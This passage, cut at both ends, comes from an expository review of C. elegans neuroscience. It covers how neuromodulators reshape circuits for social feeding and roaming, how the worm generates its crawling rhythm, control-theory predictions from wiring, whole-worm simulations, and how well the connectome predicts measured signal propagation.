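Open chloride channels lower AIA's resistance, so current from AWA has little effect. Food odor activates AWA and quiets AWC and ASK. The chloride channels then close, the resistance rises, and the same current activates AIA. *Reliability of an interneuron response depends on an integrated sensory state* compares this to an AND gate, which switches on only if all its inputs are on. A weighted sum with fixed weights can't reproduce this response, because the weight of AWA's input depends on the activity of AWC and ASK.

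### Social and solitary worms

Some wild strains of *C. elegans* crowd together where food is thick, while others, including the standard laboratory strain, spread out and feed alone. *The FMRFamide-Like Peptide Family in Nematodes* attributes the difference to a single amino acid in NPR-1, a receptor for neuropeptides. Solitary worms have a more active version of the receptor, and disabling the *npr-1* gene in the laboratory strain made those worms social too.

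Macosko, Pokala and colleagues (2009), in *A Hub-and-Spoke Circuit Drives Pheromone Attraction and Social Behavior in C. elegans*, traced this effect to a pair of neurons named RMG. In the wiring diagram, RMG looks like the hub of a wheel, with gap junctions linking it to several types of sensory neuron. These include URX, which responds to oxygen; ASK, which responds to pheromones (chemical signals from other worms); and ASH and ADL, which detect harmful chemicals. White and colleagues had classed RMG as a motor neuron because it contacts muscle. According to Emmons, it also sends chemical synapses to more cells than any other neuron in the worm.

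Macosko and colleagues found that all aspects of social behavior require high activity in RMG, and that NPR-1 keeps this activity low in solitary worms. In social strains, an active RMG strengthens ASK's response to pheromones, and hermaphrodites approach pheromone concentrations that repel solitary ones. In Rockefeller University's *Research defines neurons that control sociability in worms*, Bargmann described crowding together as "an option, not a requirement" that depends on the worm's genes and surroundings.

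The neuropeptide FLP-21 activates the receptor NPR-1. Deleting the flp-21 gene made social worms clump even more but barely changed solitary ones, so other peptides probably also activate the receptor.

Later experiments supported RMG's importance but cast doubt on part of the model. *Decoding a neural circuit controlling global animal state in C. elegans* points out that the case for the gap junctions came from anatomy and genetics, and that nobody knew whether signals crossed them or in which direction. The original model made ASK one of the hub's main outputs, driving social worms' rapid movement in high oxygen. But worms whose ASK neurons had been killed or silenced with light still changed their movement normally when oxygen changed. However, *Dissection of neuronal gap junction circuits that regulate social behavior*, by Jang, Levy and colleagues, found that worms need *unc-9*, a gene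 that encodes a gap-junction protein, in RMG itself to crowd together. So the gap junctions seem to matter, though not every cell they connect to RMG has the role the original model gave it.

The neuron ADL has two opposite effects on behavior. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid a particular pheromone, while its gap junctions with RMG promote crowding. The wiring diagram includes both sets of connections, but which effect prevails depends on the worm's state.

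### Roaming and dwelling

A worm on a patch of bacteria alternates between dwelling, when it moves slowly and reverses often, and roaming, when it crosses the patch quickly and turns less. Each state can last for minutes, and the worm can switch between them even when the food has not changed.

In 2013 Steven Flavell, Bargmann and colleagues found that two modulators have opposite effects on whether the worm roams or dwells. Serotonin promotes dwelling by opening a chloride channel called MOD-1 on its target cells. A neuropeptide called PDF promotes roaming through a receptor that raises cyclic AMP inside the cell. In recordings, the serotonin-releasing neurons were more active while worms dwelled. When the researchers used light to change the activity of cells with MOD-1, the worms dwelled for a long time, and when they used light to raise cyclic AMP in cells with the PDF receptor, the worms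 kept roaming. These experiments are much stronger evidence than the recordings alone because they show that the signals cause the states. The network of cells that send and receive the two modulators does not follow the synapses in the wiring diagram.

Several interneurons in the circuit that controls the search for food have the serotonin receptor MOD-1, as Gray notes. Serotonin also affects the search itself, and mutants that cannot make it behave abnormally after they leave food. Worms slow down when they reach a patch of bacteria, and this slowing depends on dopamine in well-fed worms and on serotonin in starved ones.

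NPR-1, the receptor that affects social feeding, also affects exploration. *G protein-coupled receptor kinase-2 (GRK-2) controls exploration through neuropeptide signaling* measured exploration by dividing a plate into squares and counting how many a single worm entered in about 20 hours. Worms without working NPR-1 entered more squares than normal worms did.

### Bargmann's argument that one map holds many circuits

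Bargmann (2012), in *Beyond the connectome*, concluded from cases like these that a wiring diagram holds several circuits at once, some active and others latent at any moment. Modulators affect which connections carry a signal by changing how easily neurons become active, how their activity develops over time and how strongly synapses act. Marder (2012), in *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits*, similarly argued that a connectome provides a "minimal structure" from which modulators build the working circuit.

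Much of Marder's evidence came from a group of about 27 neurons that moves a crab's stomach. These neurons produce a fast rhythm that runs continuously and a slower one that starts and stops. Some neurons switch from one rhythm to the other. Every neuron and synapse responds to modulators, and some synapses have no effect until the right modulator strengthens them. This is good evidence for the argument because researchers mapped the connections by recording from the cells, so they could not blame a poor map for what they failed to predict.

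Marder and two colleagues also simulated five connected neurons, with a middle cell that could join either a fast rhythm or a slow one. They could make it switch by weakening its gap junctions, the chemical synapses onto it, or the inhibition between the cells that generate the rhythms. Biologists use the term degeneracy when different circuit settings produce the same behavior. Because of degeneracy, a researcher who knows both the wiring and the behavior still can't tell from them which settings the animal uses.

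Learning may work partly by bringing a latent circuit into use. Worms are at first attracted to the smell of some harmful bacteria but lose the attraction after exposure to them. Ha and colleagues (2010), in *Functional Organization of a Neural Network for Aversive Olfactory Learning*, found that the original and learned preferences depend on different circuits within one olfactory network.

The number of synapses is also a poor guide to which connections matter. In the touch circuit, the tail receptor PLM makes 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neurons, but its essential link, to PVC, consists of two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. Only two of the front receptors' 58 synapses form the essential link to AVD. The other synapses may matter in other situations, as we would expect from Bargmann's argument.

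Biologists can map the modulators as additional wiring, as Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues did for the worm's neuropeptides. Such a map shows which cells a modulator could affect, but not how much of it is present at a given moment. That amount changes as the worm eats, starves or meets other worms.

The synaptic map still helps narrow the search, as it did for the touch circuit. Without it, Gray and colleagues would have had to choose among all 119 of the worm's neuron types.

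### Recording the brain of a moving worm

Most of these experiments tested one or a few types of neuron at a time. In 2023 Adam Atanas, Flavell and colleagues published recordings of neural activity across the brains of freely moving worms. They identified the neurons they had recorded and fitted a model of how each one's activity related to the worm's behavior.

The activity of many types of neuron reflected several kinds of movement at once. Some types tracked the worm's current actions, while others reflected its recent ones. In many neurons, the relationship between activity and movement changed with the worm's behavioral state, so a label such as "turning neuron" may be accurate in one state and misleading in another.

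*Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Kramer, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings to show that odor guides the direction and size of a worm's turns, as well as their timing. Worms without working SAA or SMD neurons made fewer turns in the right direction, and worms without SAA set off on new runs in apparently random directions. In the simplest version of the biased random walk, a worm controls when it turns but not where it ends up facing.

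Silencing RIV did not affect the choice of direction, although Gray and colleagues had found that worms without RIV lose their preference for the belly side. The results need not conflict, since Gray and colleagues tested worms that had no odor to follow. The SMB results are harder to interpret. Some SMB neurons responded to odor during navigation, which would suggest that they guide the search, but silencing SMB did not change any of the navigation behavior that Kramer and colleagues measured.

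During a reversal and the turn that follows, many neurons activate in a set order. According to Technology Networks' *How neural circuits turn smells into movement*, this order depends on tyramine, a modulator and the worm's counterpart of norepinephrine. Once the worm starts to reverse, tyramine from the neuron RIM lets other neurons change their activity in time for the turn. When researchers removed RIM's tyramine, both the sequence and the worm's navigation largely broke down. Two decades earlier, Gray and colleagues had killed RIM and found that the worms made too many short reversals. Neither that result nor RIM's synapses had suggested that its tyramine keeps the steps of a turn in order.

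## How the worm crawls

A worm crawls toward food or away from a touch by bending its body in waves. The 1986 wiring diagram includes nearly all the cells and connections that produce these waves, but it does not show how the cells produce them, and biologists still disagree about part of the answer.

### Muscles, motor neurons and two open questions

The worm moves its body with 95 muscle cells, arranged in rows along its back (dorsal) and belly (ventral) sides. Where the dorsal muscles contract and the ventral ones relax, the body bends toward the back, and a moment later the two sides swap roles. A worm on agar goes through this cycle about once a second, according to *An extrasynaptic GABAergic signal modulates a pattern of forward movement*. Each part of the body bends slightly later than the part in front of it, so the bend travels from head to tail and pushes the worm forward. When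 the worm reverses, the bend travels from tail to head.

Motor neurons in the ventral nerve cord control the muscles behind the neck. The B neurons drive forward crawling and the A neurons drive backward crawling. Both release acetylcholine, which makes muscles contract, while the D neurons release GABA, which relaxes them. Seven of the B neurons (DB) act on dorsal muscles and 11 (VB) on ventral muscles. The two further classes are AS and VC. Among the command interneurons of the touch circuit, AVB connects mainly to the B neurons and AVA mainly to the A neurons.

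The diagram explains why the two sides do not contract together. Each B neuron excites the muscle on its own side and a D neuron that inhibits the muscle on the opposite side. But the diagram does not explain where the rhythm starts or how the bend travels.

In leeches and lampreys, the rhythm of swimming comes from central pattern generators, groups of neurons that keep producing a rhythm even in a nerve cord removed from the body. One common design has two groups of neurons that inhibit each other and so alternate in activity. Wen, Po and colleagues (2012), in *Proprioceptive Coupling within Motor Neurons Drives C. elegans Forward Locomotion*, found no connections in the worm's motor circuit that they could easily interpret this way. Worms without GABA still pass waves down their bodies, so inhibition by the D neurons is not essential. The circuit also has no separate sensory neurons that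 could signal to each motor neuron how much the body nearby is bending.

One clue in the micrographs was that the branches of the B neurons continue toward the tail well past their last synapses. The 1986 paper included a suggestion by Russell and Byerly that motor neurons might sense stretch themselves, perhaps through these bare branches. If so, information about bending should travel from the tail end of the neuron toward the head.

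### How a bend travels

Wen and colleagues tested this with microfluidic chips, which have channels narrow enough to hold part of a worm still while the rest moves. When they held the middle of a worm in a straight channel, waves from the head traveled normally as far as the channel. The wave reappeared behind a channel 0.1 millimeters long, but when the channel was longer than 0.2 millimeters, about a fifth of the worm's length, the body behind it bent much less and the muscles there lost their rhythmic activity.

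When part of a worm was in a curved channel, its free tail bent in the same direction as the channel and in proportion to the channel's curvature. When the researchers used air pressure to reverse the curve, the tail reversed its bend about 0.3 seconds later. This is good evidence that each part of the worm bends because the part in front of it has bent.

They then looked for the cells responsible. The tail still followed the channel when they disabled the A or the D neurons, or killed DVA, an interneuron that senses bending and runs the length of the body. Muscles also pass current to each other through gap junctions, but the worms did not need these junctions either. The tail stopped following only when they disabled the B neurons. Recordings supported this result, since bending the body toward the back made a dorsal B neuron more active than its ventral neighbor, and bending it toward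 the belly did the opposite. The B neurons were therefore the right cells, as the anatomy had suggested, but the direction it had suggested was wrong.

Wen and colleagues turned these findings into a formula for the wavelength λ of the worm's bends:

λ = 2π*l* / (ω × [*C*(λ/2π)⁴/*b* + τ])

Here *l* is the distance over which one bend affects the body behind it (about 0.2 millimeters), ω is 2π times the number of bending cycles per second, *C* is the drag of the surroundings, *b* is the body's stiffness, and τ is the delay in passing on a bend, estimated at 0.075 seconds. In water, drag is so small that the wavelength is roughly *l* / (frequency × τ). At two cycles a second, this gives 0.2 / (2 × 0.075), or about 1.3 millimeters, for a worm one millimeter long. In thick fluid, the drag term grows and the wave gets shorter.

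In real worms, the wavelength also falls, from about 1.5 body lengths in water to 0.65 in a medium 10,000 times as viscous, and the formula closely matches the measurements in between. Because τ comes from how fast waves travel in water, the match in water is not an independent test, but the formula also predicts how the wavelength changes with viscosity. It does not explain the rhythm itself, since the model assumes that something near the head produces it.

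### More than one source of rhythm

The head does not seem to be the only source of the worm's undulation. Fouad, Teng and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed rhythm generators underlie Caenorhabditis elegans forward locomotion*, used light to paralyze parts of worms whose muscles contained a light-sensitive protein that relaxes them. When they paralyzed the front third of the body, the tail kept undulating, faster than before. When they paralyzed only the neck, the head and tail undulated at different frequencies.

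Signals from the head could still have driven the tail through the nerve cords, so Fouad and colleagues cut both cords with a laser. The middle of the body and the tail each produced their own waves after the team cut the cords in two places and damaged the neurons in the head. The smallest stretch of cord that clearly produced its own waves contained only five B neurons. Killing all the DB neurons and most of the VB neurons stopped the tail's separate rhythm in all 102 trials.

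These results only partly conflict with those of Wen and colleagues. Fouad and colleagues also found that paralyzing a region just behind the middle of the worm mostly stopped the tail. They mainly dispute the idea that bends start only in the head, and one bend can still set off the next even if other parts of the body can start bends too. The middle of the body also influences the head. When Fouad and colleagues relaxed the middle with two flashes of light per second, the head shifted to one cycle per second, about what one would expect if the body is straight twice in each cycle.

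A healthy worm's head and tail usually move at the same rhythm. Of 41 worms that swam from thin fluid into patches of thick fluid, six briefly moved their heads slowly while their tails kept up a faster rhythm.

Gao, Guan and colleagues (2018) studied backward crawling in a companion paper, *Excitatory motor neurons are local oscillators for backward locomotion*. Killing all the command interneurons left worms bent in several places and almost unable to travel. When the B neurons were killed as well, the worms crawled backward with strong, regular bends, so the A neurons can produce the backward wave without the cells that normally control them. Killing some of the A neurons in one region slowed the wave there but hardly affected it elsewhere.

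Gao and colleagues also opened up worms and recorded the electrical input to their muscles. In 70% of the preparations without interneurons and B neurons, the input came in regular bursts about 90 seconds apart. This suggests that the A neurons have their own rhythm, but it is far slower than the bends of a crawling worm, so it is unclear how the cells set the pace in an intact animal.

During forward crawling, strong current through the gap junctions between AVB and the B neurons can make B neurons in the middle of the body oscillate, and it helps the wave travel. Weaker electrical links between the motor neurons let the head and body influence each other. The wiring diagram does not show how much current each of these junctions carries.

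Biologists now broadly agree that the A and B neurons help generate the waves as well as pass on commands, that different cells produce the forward and backward waves, and that the worm coordinates the parts of its body by sensing how they bend. Fouad and colleagues described the source of the head's rhythm as unknown. Yeon, Kim and colleagues (2018) found in *A sensory-motor neuron type mediates proprioceptive coordination of steering in C. elegans* that the SMDD neurons, which bend the head, also sense how far it has bent.

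Fouad and colleagues did not test the AS neurons, but *Functionally asymmetric motor neurons contribute to coordinating locomotion of Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that silencing them stops the wave. Modelers often leave these neurons out. *Synchronization properties* follows earlier models in excluding them from its main forward and backward circuits, which keeps the two circuits separate but omits cells that the worm seems to need.

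### Why simulations have not settled the dispute

Researchers still disagree about whether B neurons oscillate by themselves or need feedback from a moving body. The cut-cord experiments cannot decide this, because the tails could still bend and the B neurons could sense the bending. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025, *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion*) recorded two neighboring B neurons, one dorsal and one ventral, in worms held in a bent position. The two cells were active almost in step and showed no regular rhythm, whereas in a crawling worm they alternate. The researchers concluded that the rhythm probably comes from a loop in which a B neuron contracts a muscle and the muscle's change of shape then quiets the neuron. This is plausible, but a worm that cannot move may also get less drive from AVB, so the lack of rhythm in held worms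 does not prove that B neurons could never oscillate alone.

Simulations don't settle how the worm generates its rhythm, because models with very different mechanisms can produce undulation. Boyle, Berri and Cohen's model in *Gait modulation in C. elegans* relies on sensory feedback to make the rhythm, and it reproduces the whole range of movement from swimming to crawling. Anwar, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenously oscillating motoneurons produce undulatory output in a connectome-based neuromechanical model*, got undulation from motor neurons that oscillate by themselves, without any sensing of bends.

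A third possibility is that the rhythm comes from the connections among cells that would not oscillate alone. In *Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator*, Olivares, Izquierdo and Beer (2018) tested whether a repeating unit of the worm's nerve cord could do this, using an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best of many trial settings. In *A Neuromechanical Model of Multiple Network Rhythmic Pattern Generators for Forward Locomotion* (2021), they put such a circuit into a simulated body and found several groups of settings that made the body crawl without self-oscillating cells or stretch feedback.

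This is another example of degeneracy, because all three mechanisms are compatible with both the wiring diagram and the crawling. A model that crawls therefore shows only that its mechanism is possible.

### A prediction from wiring alone

In 2017 Gang Yan, Albert-László Barabási, William Schafer and colleagues asked which neurons the worm needs for movement, using only the wiring. They borrowed from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies whether inputs at a few points can steer a whole system. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, which follows their approach, represents the worm as a network of 279 neurons and 95 muscles, with outside stimuli entering through the touch receptors. Near a resting state, such a network behaves approximately as follows:

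d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*,  *y* = *Cx*

Here *x* is the activity of every neuron and muscle, *A* contains the connections, *u* is the stimulus, *B* marks which cells receive it, *C* selects the muscles, and *y* is their activity. The number of muscles that the stimuli can control independently is the rank of the matrix [*CB*, *CAB*, *CA*²*B*, …], which is its number of linearly independent columns. Each extra factor of *A* represents routes one connection longer.

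If a stimulated neuron connects directly to two muscles, both receive the same signal, scaled differently, so an experimenter can freely control only one of them. If the signal reaches the second muscle through another neuron instead, the extra step lets a suitably timed stimulus control both.

The rank is the same for almost any connection strengths, so Yan and colleagues did not need to know the sign or strength of any connection. They removed each class of neuron from the network in turn and found that the number of steerable muscles fell for 12 classes. Earlier ablations had linked 11 of them to movement. The twelfth was PDB, a single motor neuron near the tail whose function was unknown.

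The researchers then killed the PDB neuron with a laser. The worms still crawled, but the difference between their deep dorsal and ventral bends became significantly smaller.

The theory correctly identified PDB, a neuron that nobody had studied, using less information than most of the models above use. But it predicted only that losing PDB would reduce control of the muscles, so many different defects would have counted as a success. PDB is also a motor neuron, so one might guess without any theory that killing it would affect some movement. To judge the method, we would need to know how often killing neurons it predicts are unimportant also has an effect.

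Yan and colleagues tested the theory on the DD neurons, the D neurons that relax dorsal muscles. The theory predicted that killing a single DD neuron would matter only if it was DD4, DD5 or DD6. Killing DD4 or DD5 did change how the rear of the body moved, and killing DD2 or DD3 did not. The method correctly distinguished between cells of the same type, which makes this result more convincing than the PDB one, though it involves only four cells.

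Other analyses also start from the wiring alone. In *Control of Neuronal Network in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Badhwar and Bagler (2015) used control theory to identify "driver neurons" that could in principle control the whole network. In *Symmetry group factorization reveals the structure-function relation in the neural connectome*, Morone and Makse (2019) found symmetries in the crawling circuit that divide it into groups matching broad, known functions. Because those functions were known beforehand, the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be.

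Control theory also does not settle the dispute about rhythm. It can show whether some stimulus could put the muscles into a given state, but not whether the worm ever produces that stimulus. It treats the network as linear near rest, while a lasting rhythm that returns to its original amplitude after a disturbance requires nonlinear behavior.

### Simulating the whole worm

Since the 1990s, several groups have tried to simulate the whole worm. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, an essay by a former worm researcher, lists projects at the University of Oregon, Sony and Hiroshima University that preceded OpenWorm, a collaboration that began in the early 2010s.

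In *c302*, OpenWorm's modeling software, the example network for forward crawling includes only the two AVB cells, 18 B neurons, 19 D neurons and the muscles. Every connection has the same strength, however many synapses the connectome records, and the modelers replaced some of the recorded connections with their own. OpenWorm's design document *DD023 Proprioceptive Feedback and Motor Coordination* describes adding B neurons that sense the curve of the body, because the earlier version lacked this feedback.

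The thesis *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* presents modWorm, a model that combines the complete connectome with seven modules for things such as the electrical behavior of the cells, the muscles and feedback from bending. The model moves forward or backward when given the appropriate stimulus or push.

In 2024 researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University published *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*. They gave the simulated neurons realistic shapes, connected them according to the connectome, and placed the network in a soft body in a simulated fluid. They then adjusted the connection strengths until the correlations between the simulated neurons' activity roughly matched those in recordings from real worms. The model moves toward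 an attractant in a zigzag, as real worms do.

The essay is much more critical because the model includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, can only zigzag forward, and does not learn, whereas real worms learn and even genetically identical ones differ in behavior. These criticisms are fair if the model is judged as a simulation of the whole worm, but less so if it is judged as a study of how a nervous system and a body interact.

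A more basic problem with the fitting is degeneracy, meaning that many different sets of connection strengths could produce similar correlations. Researchers could rule out some of these sets by stimulating neurons one at a time and recording how the others respond.

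## What happens when each worm neuron is stimulated in turn

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate most of the neurons in the worm's head one at a time, recorded how the others responded, and compiled the results into a signal propagation map. This is the most direct test so far of whether the wiring diagram predicts how signals flow, and predictions from the wiring did poorly. A year later, Andrew Leifer, whose laboratory made the map, and two colleagues reported that a model restricted to the worm's known connections predicts the same kind of recordings well. Both results can be right because the two studies used the wiring in different ways.

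### Making the map

Two neurons have an anatomical connection if a synapse or a gap junction joins them. Randi and colleagues call two neurons functionally connected if stimulating one reliably changes the activity of the other, even if the signal passes through several other cells or does not use synapses at all. A functional connection is better evidence of influence than correlated activity, since two neurons can be active together only because a third drives both.

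The researchers engineered worms in which every neuron had a protein system that responds to purple light, a fluorescent calcium indicator, and colors that helped identify the cell. A laser spot about the size of a neuron could then activate a single cell, and the target did not respond if the spot was 4 microns too high or too low. Every 30 seconds a computer picked a neuron, mostly at random, and the laser stimulated it for up to half a second. This raised calcium in the brain about as much as an odor does.

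The recordings covered 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each. The worms were awake but could hardly move. Even when free to crawl, these engineered worms moved at 0.02 to 0.03 millimeters per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms.

The recordings covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs of them. That is 66% of the possible pairs, counting neuron A's effect on neuron B and B's effect on A as separate pairs. The number of measurements per pair ranged from 1 to 59.

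Calcium also rises and falls on its own, so the researchers compared each pair's recordings with recordings made without stimulation. They accepted a functional connection only if the difference was large and consistent enough to keep the expected share of false positives below 5%. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed. A separate test identified pairs they could confidently call unconnected. Many pairs failed both tests, so a pair missing from the 1,310 may still be connected.

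For the responses they detected, Randi and colleagues also fitted a kernel, a curve that describes how activity in the stimulated cell *j* turns into activity in the responding cell *i*:

activity of *i* at time *t* = ∫ *k*ᵢⱼ(*s*) × (activity of *j* at time *t* − *s*) d*s*

The value *k*ᵢⱼ(*s*) is the effect that *j*'s activity has on *i* after a delay of *s* seconds. The kernel is positive if *j* excites *i* and negative if *j* inhibits *i*. Its height gives the strength of the effect, and its shape gives the timing. Kernels for the same pair of neurons varied between trials and between worms, and the response sometimes changed sign. Even so, they were usually more alike than kernels from different pairs.

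### How well the wiring predicted the responses

The wiring diagram was a fair guide to which neurons respond. Directly connected pairs were the most likely to be functionally connected, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route through the diagram got longer. The shortest route between two functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs were not functionally connected. This may be partly because Randi and colleagues counted two cells as anatomically connected if even one of four mapped worms had a single synapse between them, and some of those synapses may do very little.

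The researchers predicted whether a response would be excitatory or inhibitory from earlier estimates based on which transmitter a neuron makes and which receptors its partners make. This works better than the convention that only GABA inhibits. For example, stimulating SAADL, a neuron involved in turning, inhibited the sensory neuron OLLR. SAADL releases acetylcholine, which normally excites, but OLL neurons have an acetylcholine receptor that opens a chloride channel, which inhibits them. The method fails for the temperature-sensing neuron AFD. Its target AIY has receptors through which AFD's glutamate can inhibit it, but AFD excites AIY because it also releases neuropeptides.

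Of the functional connections, 11% were inhibitory, compared with an earlier estimate of about 20% of the worm's synaptic contacts. The true share is probably higher than 11%, because a calcium recording can show inhibition only in a neuron that is already active.

Predicting the strength of responses was much harder. A synapse count describes only the direct connection between two cells, but a measured response includes the effects of every route between them. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the network. They set the strength of each connection from its synapse count, used the estimated signs, and filled in everything else with values that worm modelers commonly assume. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the peak responses of the other neurons with the measured ones.

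Pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to have larger measured responses, but many neurons responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response. Across all pairs, *R*², which is 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero. This means the predictions were further from the measurements than if the model had predicted the average measured response for every pair. The comparison did not test the timing of responses, which the wiring diagram doesn't record and the model took from common assumptions.

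The researchers then let a computer choose the best sign and strength for every connection in the diagram, without adding new connections. Agreement improved but was still poor. The model's other assumptions could explain this, as Randi and colleagues acknowledge, but the directly connected pairs that did not respond are a problem for the wiring diagram under any model.

The researchers also tried to predict which neurons are active together in worms that nobody stimulates. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the simulated network did somewhat better, and the measured kernels did best. Measurements of activity unsurprisingly predicted activity better than anatomy did, but the test was not circular, because the unstimulated recordings came from worms without the light-sensitive proteins. The kernels did much better when the researchers drove the simulation through six neurons instead of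 all of them. They selected the six that gave the best match, so some of that improvement may come from the selection.

The failure of synapse counts was already known. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Eviatar Yemini and colleagues had found no correlation between the connectome and whole-brain recordings in 2021. Yemini recalled that some neuroscientists could not believe the result, while others found it as natural as the difference between hardware and software.

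### Signals between cells that share no synapse

Neurons release most neuropeptides, and modulators such as serotonin and dopamine, from a separate type of sac called a dense-core vesicle. These chemicals can act on cells that share no synapse with the neuron that released them, which is called extrasynaptic signaling. To find out how much this signaling contributes, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms without a working *unc-31* gene, which neurons need to release the contents of these vesicles.

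The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections than normal worms, but many remained, as one would expect if synapses and gap junctions carry most fast signals. The mutants' responses agreed somewhat better with predictions from the wiring than those of normal worms did. The agreement was still poor, so the missing peptides account for only part of the discrepancy.

The clearest case is RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses. Many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it, including URX, ADL and AWB. The shortest routes from RID to these three take two or three steps and all rely on single-contact synapses that appear in just one of the four mapped worms. In the mutants, these responses were weaker or absent. All three cells also make receptors for peptides that RID releases. RID glowed too dimly for the usual analysis, so the researchers had to include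 trials in which they could not confirm that the laser had activated it. Even so, the wiring, the mutants and the receptors all suggest that RID signals to these cells by releasing peptides.

Randi and colleagues then found 53 other pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but, with high confidence, not functionally connected in the mutants. In one pair, M3L, a neuron in the pharynx, signals to the sensory neuron URYVL, though no synapse or gap junction joins them. In another, the right AVD neuron signals to the left one. The AVD neurons are command interneurons that carry head-touch signals to the circuit for backward movement, and they have almost no direct connection to each other.

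The 53 pairs are only about 4% of the functional connections. The real number is probably larger, because the test misses pairs that use synapses and peptides together. But *unc-31* mutants lack normal peptide release all their lives, so some responses may have disappeared because the whole network was in a different state.

The responses in these pairs were about as fast as the others, and some took less than a second. In the feeding and social behaviors described earlier, modulators changed how circuits behave over minutes, but here they made individual neurons respond almost as they would to a synapse. Randi and colleagues suggest that the worm's small size may help, since a peptide travels only a short distance, and that peptides may act more slowly or less widely in a mammal's brain.

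### The size of the peptide network

Biologists infer the peptide network from genes. If neuron A makes a peptide and neuron B makes a receptor that responds to it, then A can in principle signal to B. *The multilayer connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley and colleagues, 2016) added such signals to the synaptic map as further layers. In 2023 Isabel Beets and colleagues published a systematic screen of which worm peptides activate which receptors, and Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues combined such data with gene expression in single neurons.

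Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, count 3,250 direct connections among the 188 head neurons in the synaptic network, or about 17 outgoing connections per neuron. The Transmitter reports that neurons have more connections on average in the peptide network of Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues than in the synaptic one. AVD is among the 25 most connected neurons in the peptide network and one of the cells found most often in the mutant experiments.

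Most of the 53 pairs make a matching peptide and receptor, as M3L and URYVL do. But peptide connections are so common that many pairs chosen at random would also match, so a match is only modest evidence. The genes also don't show where on a neuron the peptides leave or where the receptors sit, and two neurons with a match may be too far apart for the signal to arrive.

### Comparing the shapes of the two networks

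Even if the wiring diagram cannot predict individual responses, its overall structure might be a good guide to how signals spread. Biologists often search a connectome for groups of closely related neurons or for hubs with unusually many connections. Dvali and colleagues tested whether the groups and hubs in the wiring match those in the signal propagation map.

They reduced both maps to yes-or-no tables for the same 188 neurons, then used a stochastic block model, a statistical method that sorts neurons into communities whose members connect to the rest of the network in similar ways.

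| Feature | Wiring | Signal propagation map |
|---|---|---|
| Connections among 188 head neurons | 3,250 | 1,151 |
| Communities | 20 | 6 |
| Left and right twins of a neuron | 38 times as likely to share a community as not | Twice as likely |
| Hub neurons | Mostly interneurons | Sensory, motor and interneurons |
| Overall direction | From sensory neurons to interneurons to motor neurons | No clear direction |

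The two sets of communities had little in common, scoring 0.105 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. Forcing the method to find the same number of communities in both networks made the match worse. When Dvali and colleagues adjusted the maps to have the same number of connections, the wiring still produced more communities, so its greater density does not explain the difference.

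The pharynx was the main exception. All 20 of its neurons form one community in the wiring, and 15 of them share a community in the signal propagation map, as expected from its having only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. But the pharynx is less isolated than it looks in the wiring diagram, because its neurons affect many cells elsewhere in the head, perhaps through peptides like those M3L releases. Dvali and colleagues suggest that these neurons may pass on signals about feeding.

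The anatomical and functional networks also agree on the importance of the left and right AVE neurons, which help drive the worm backward. Each network has a rich club, a set of hubs that are densely connected to each other, and the AVE neurons are the only cells in both clubs. Otherwise, neurons with many anatomical connections did not usually have many functional ones (the correlation was 0.22). In the signal propagation map, nearly all the interneurons for crawling are in the same community as the sensory neurons of the amphids, so both ends of the route from a smell to a reversal are in one group. In the wiring diagram, these neurons are spread across several communities.

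Some of the mismatch comes from the measurements. Neurons observed more often tended to have more functional connections (a correlation of 0.71), though Dvali and colleagues argue that the hubs have more connections than this can explain. The map also misses weak responses and much of the inhibition, and a yes-or-no table leaves out the strength of each connection.

More importantly, the two networks would differ even if every signal in the worm went through a synapse, because the wiring diagram shows direct connections while the signal propagation map shows the combined effect of all routes. So these findings are good evidence against inferring a neuron's role from its place in the wiring diagram, but they don't show that the wiring has little influence on the signals. Anatomical hubs do seem to matter, since *Synchronization properties* cites recordings in which silencing several hub neurons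 disrupted the pattern of activity across the brain.

### Differences between worms, sexes and species

The signal propagation map is an average over 113 worms and may not describe any one of them exactly. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* argues that averaged maps are useful for working out what groups of neurons do in general but cannot explain changes in behavior over seconds or minutes, partly because a worm can learn within a minute-long trial. Some worms also roam more than others.

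The two sexes have partly different wiring. Yemini told The Transmitter that, in his group's unpublished data, these differences don't match the differences in brain activity. This claim is hard to give much weight until the data are published.

Related species have the same types of neuron but use peptides differently. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* compares gene expression in *C. elegans* and relatives such as *C. briggsae* and *C. tropicalis*. Expression of peptide receptor genes varied more between species than expression of peptide genes, but peptide genes varied too. The neurons AWB, AWC, BAG and NSM consistently express the peptide gene *nlp-3*, while ASK expresses it only in *C. elegans*. A peptide map of one species is therefore not a reliable guide to another, even if their neurons correspond one to one.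 The study measured gene expression rather than neuronal responses, so it is still unknown how much the signals themselves differ.

### A model confined to the known connections

Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, used the wiring diagram only to decide which connections could exist, and learned their signs and strengths from the recordings. Their model is a linear dynamical system with noise, which in its usual form looks like this:

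*x*(*t* + 1) = *A* *x*(*t*) + *B* *u*(*t*) + noise

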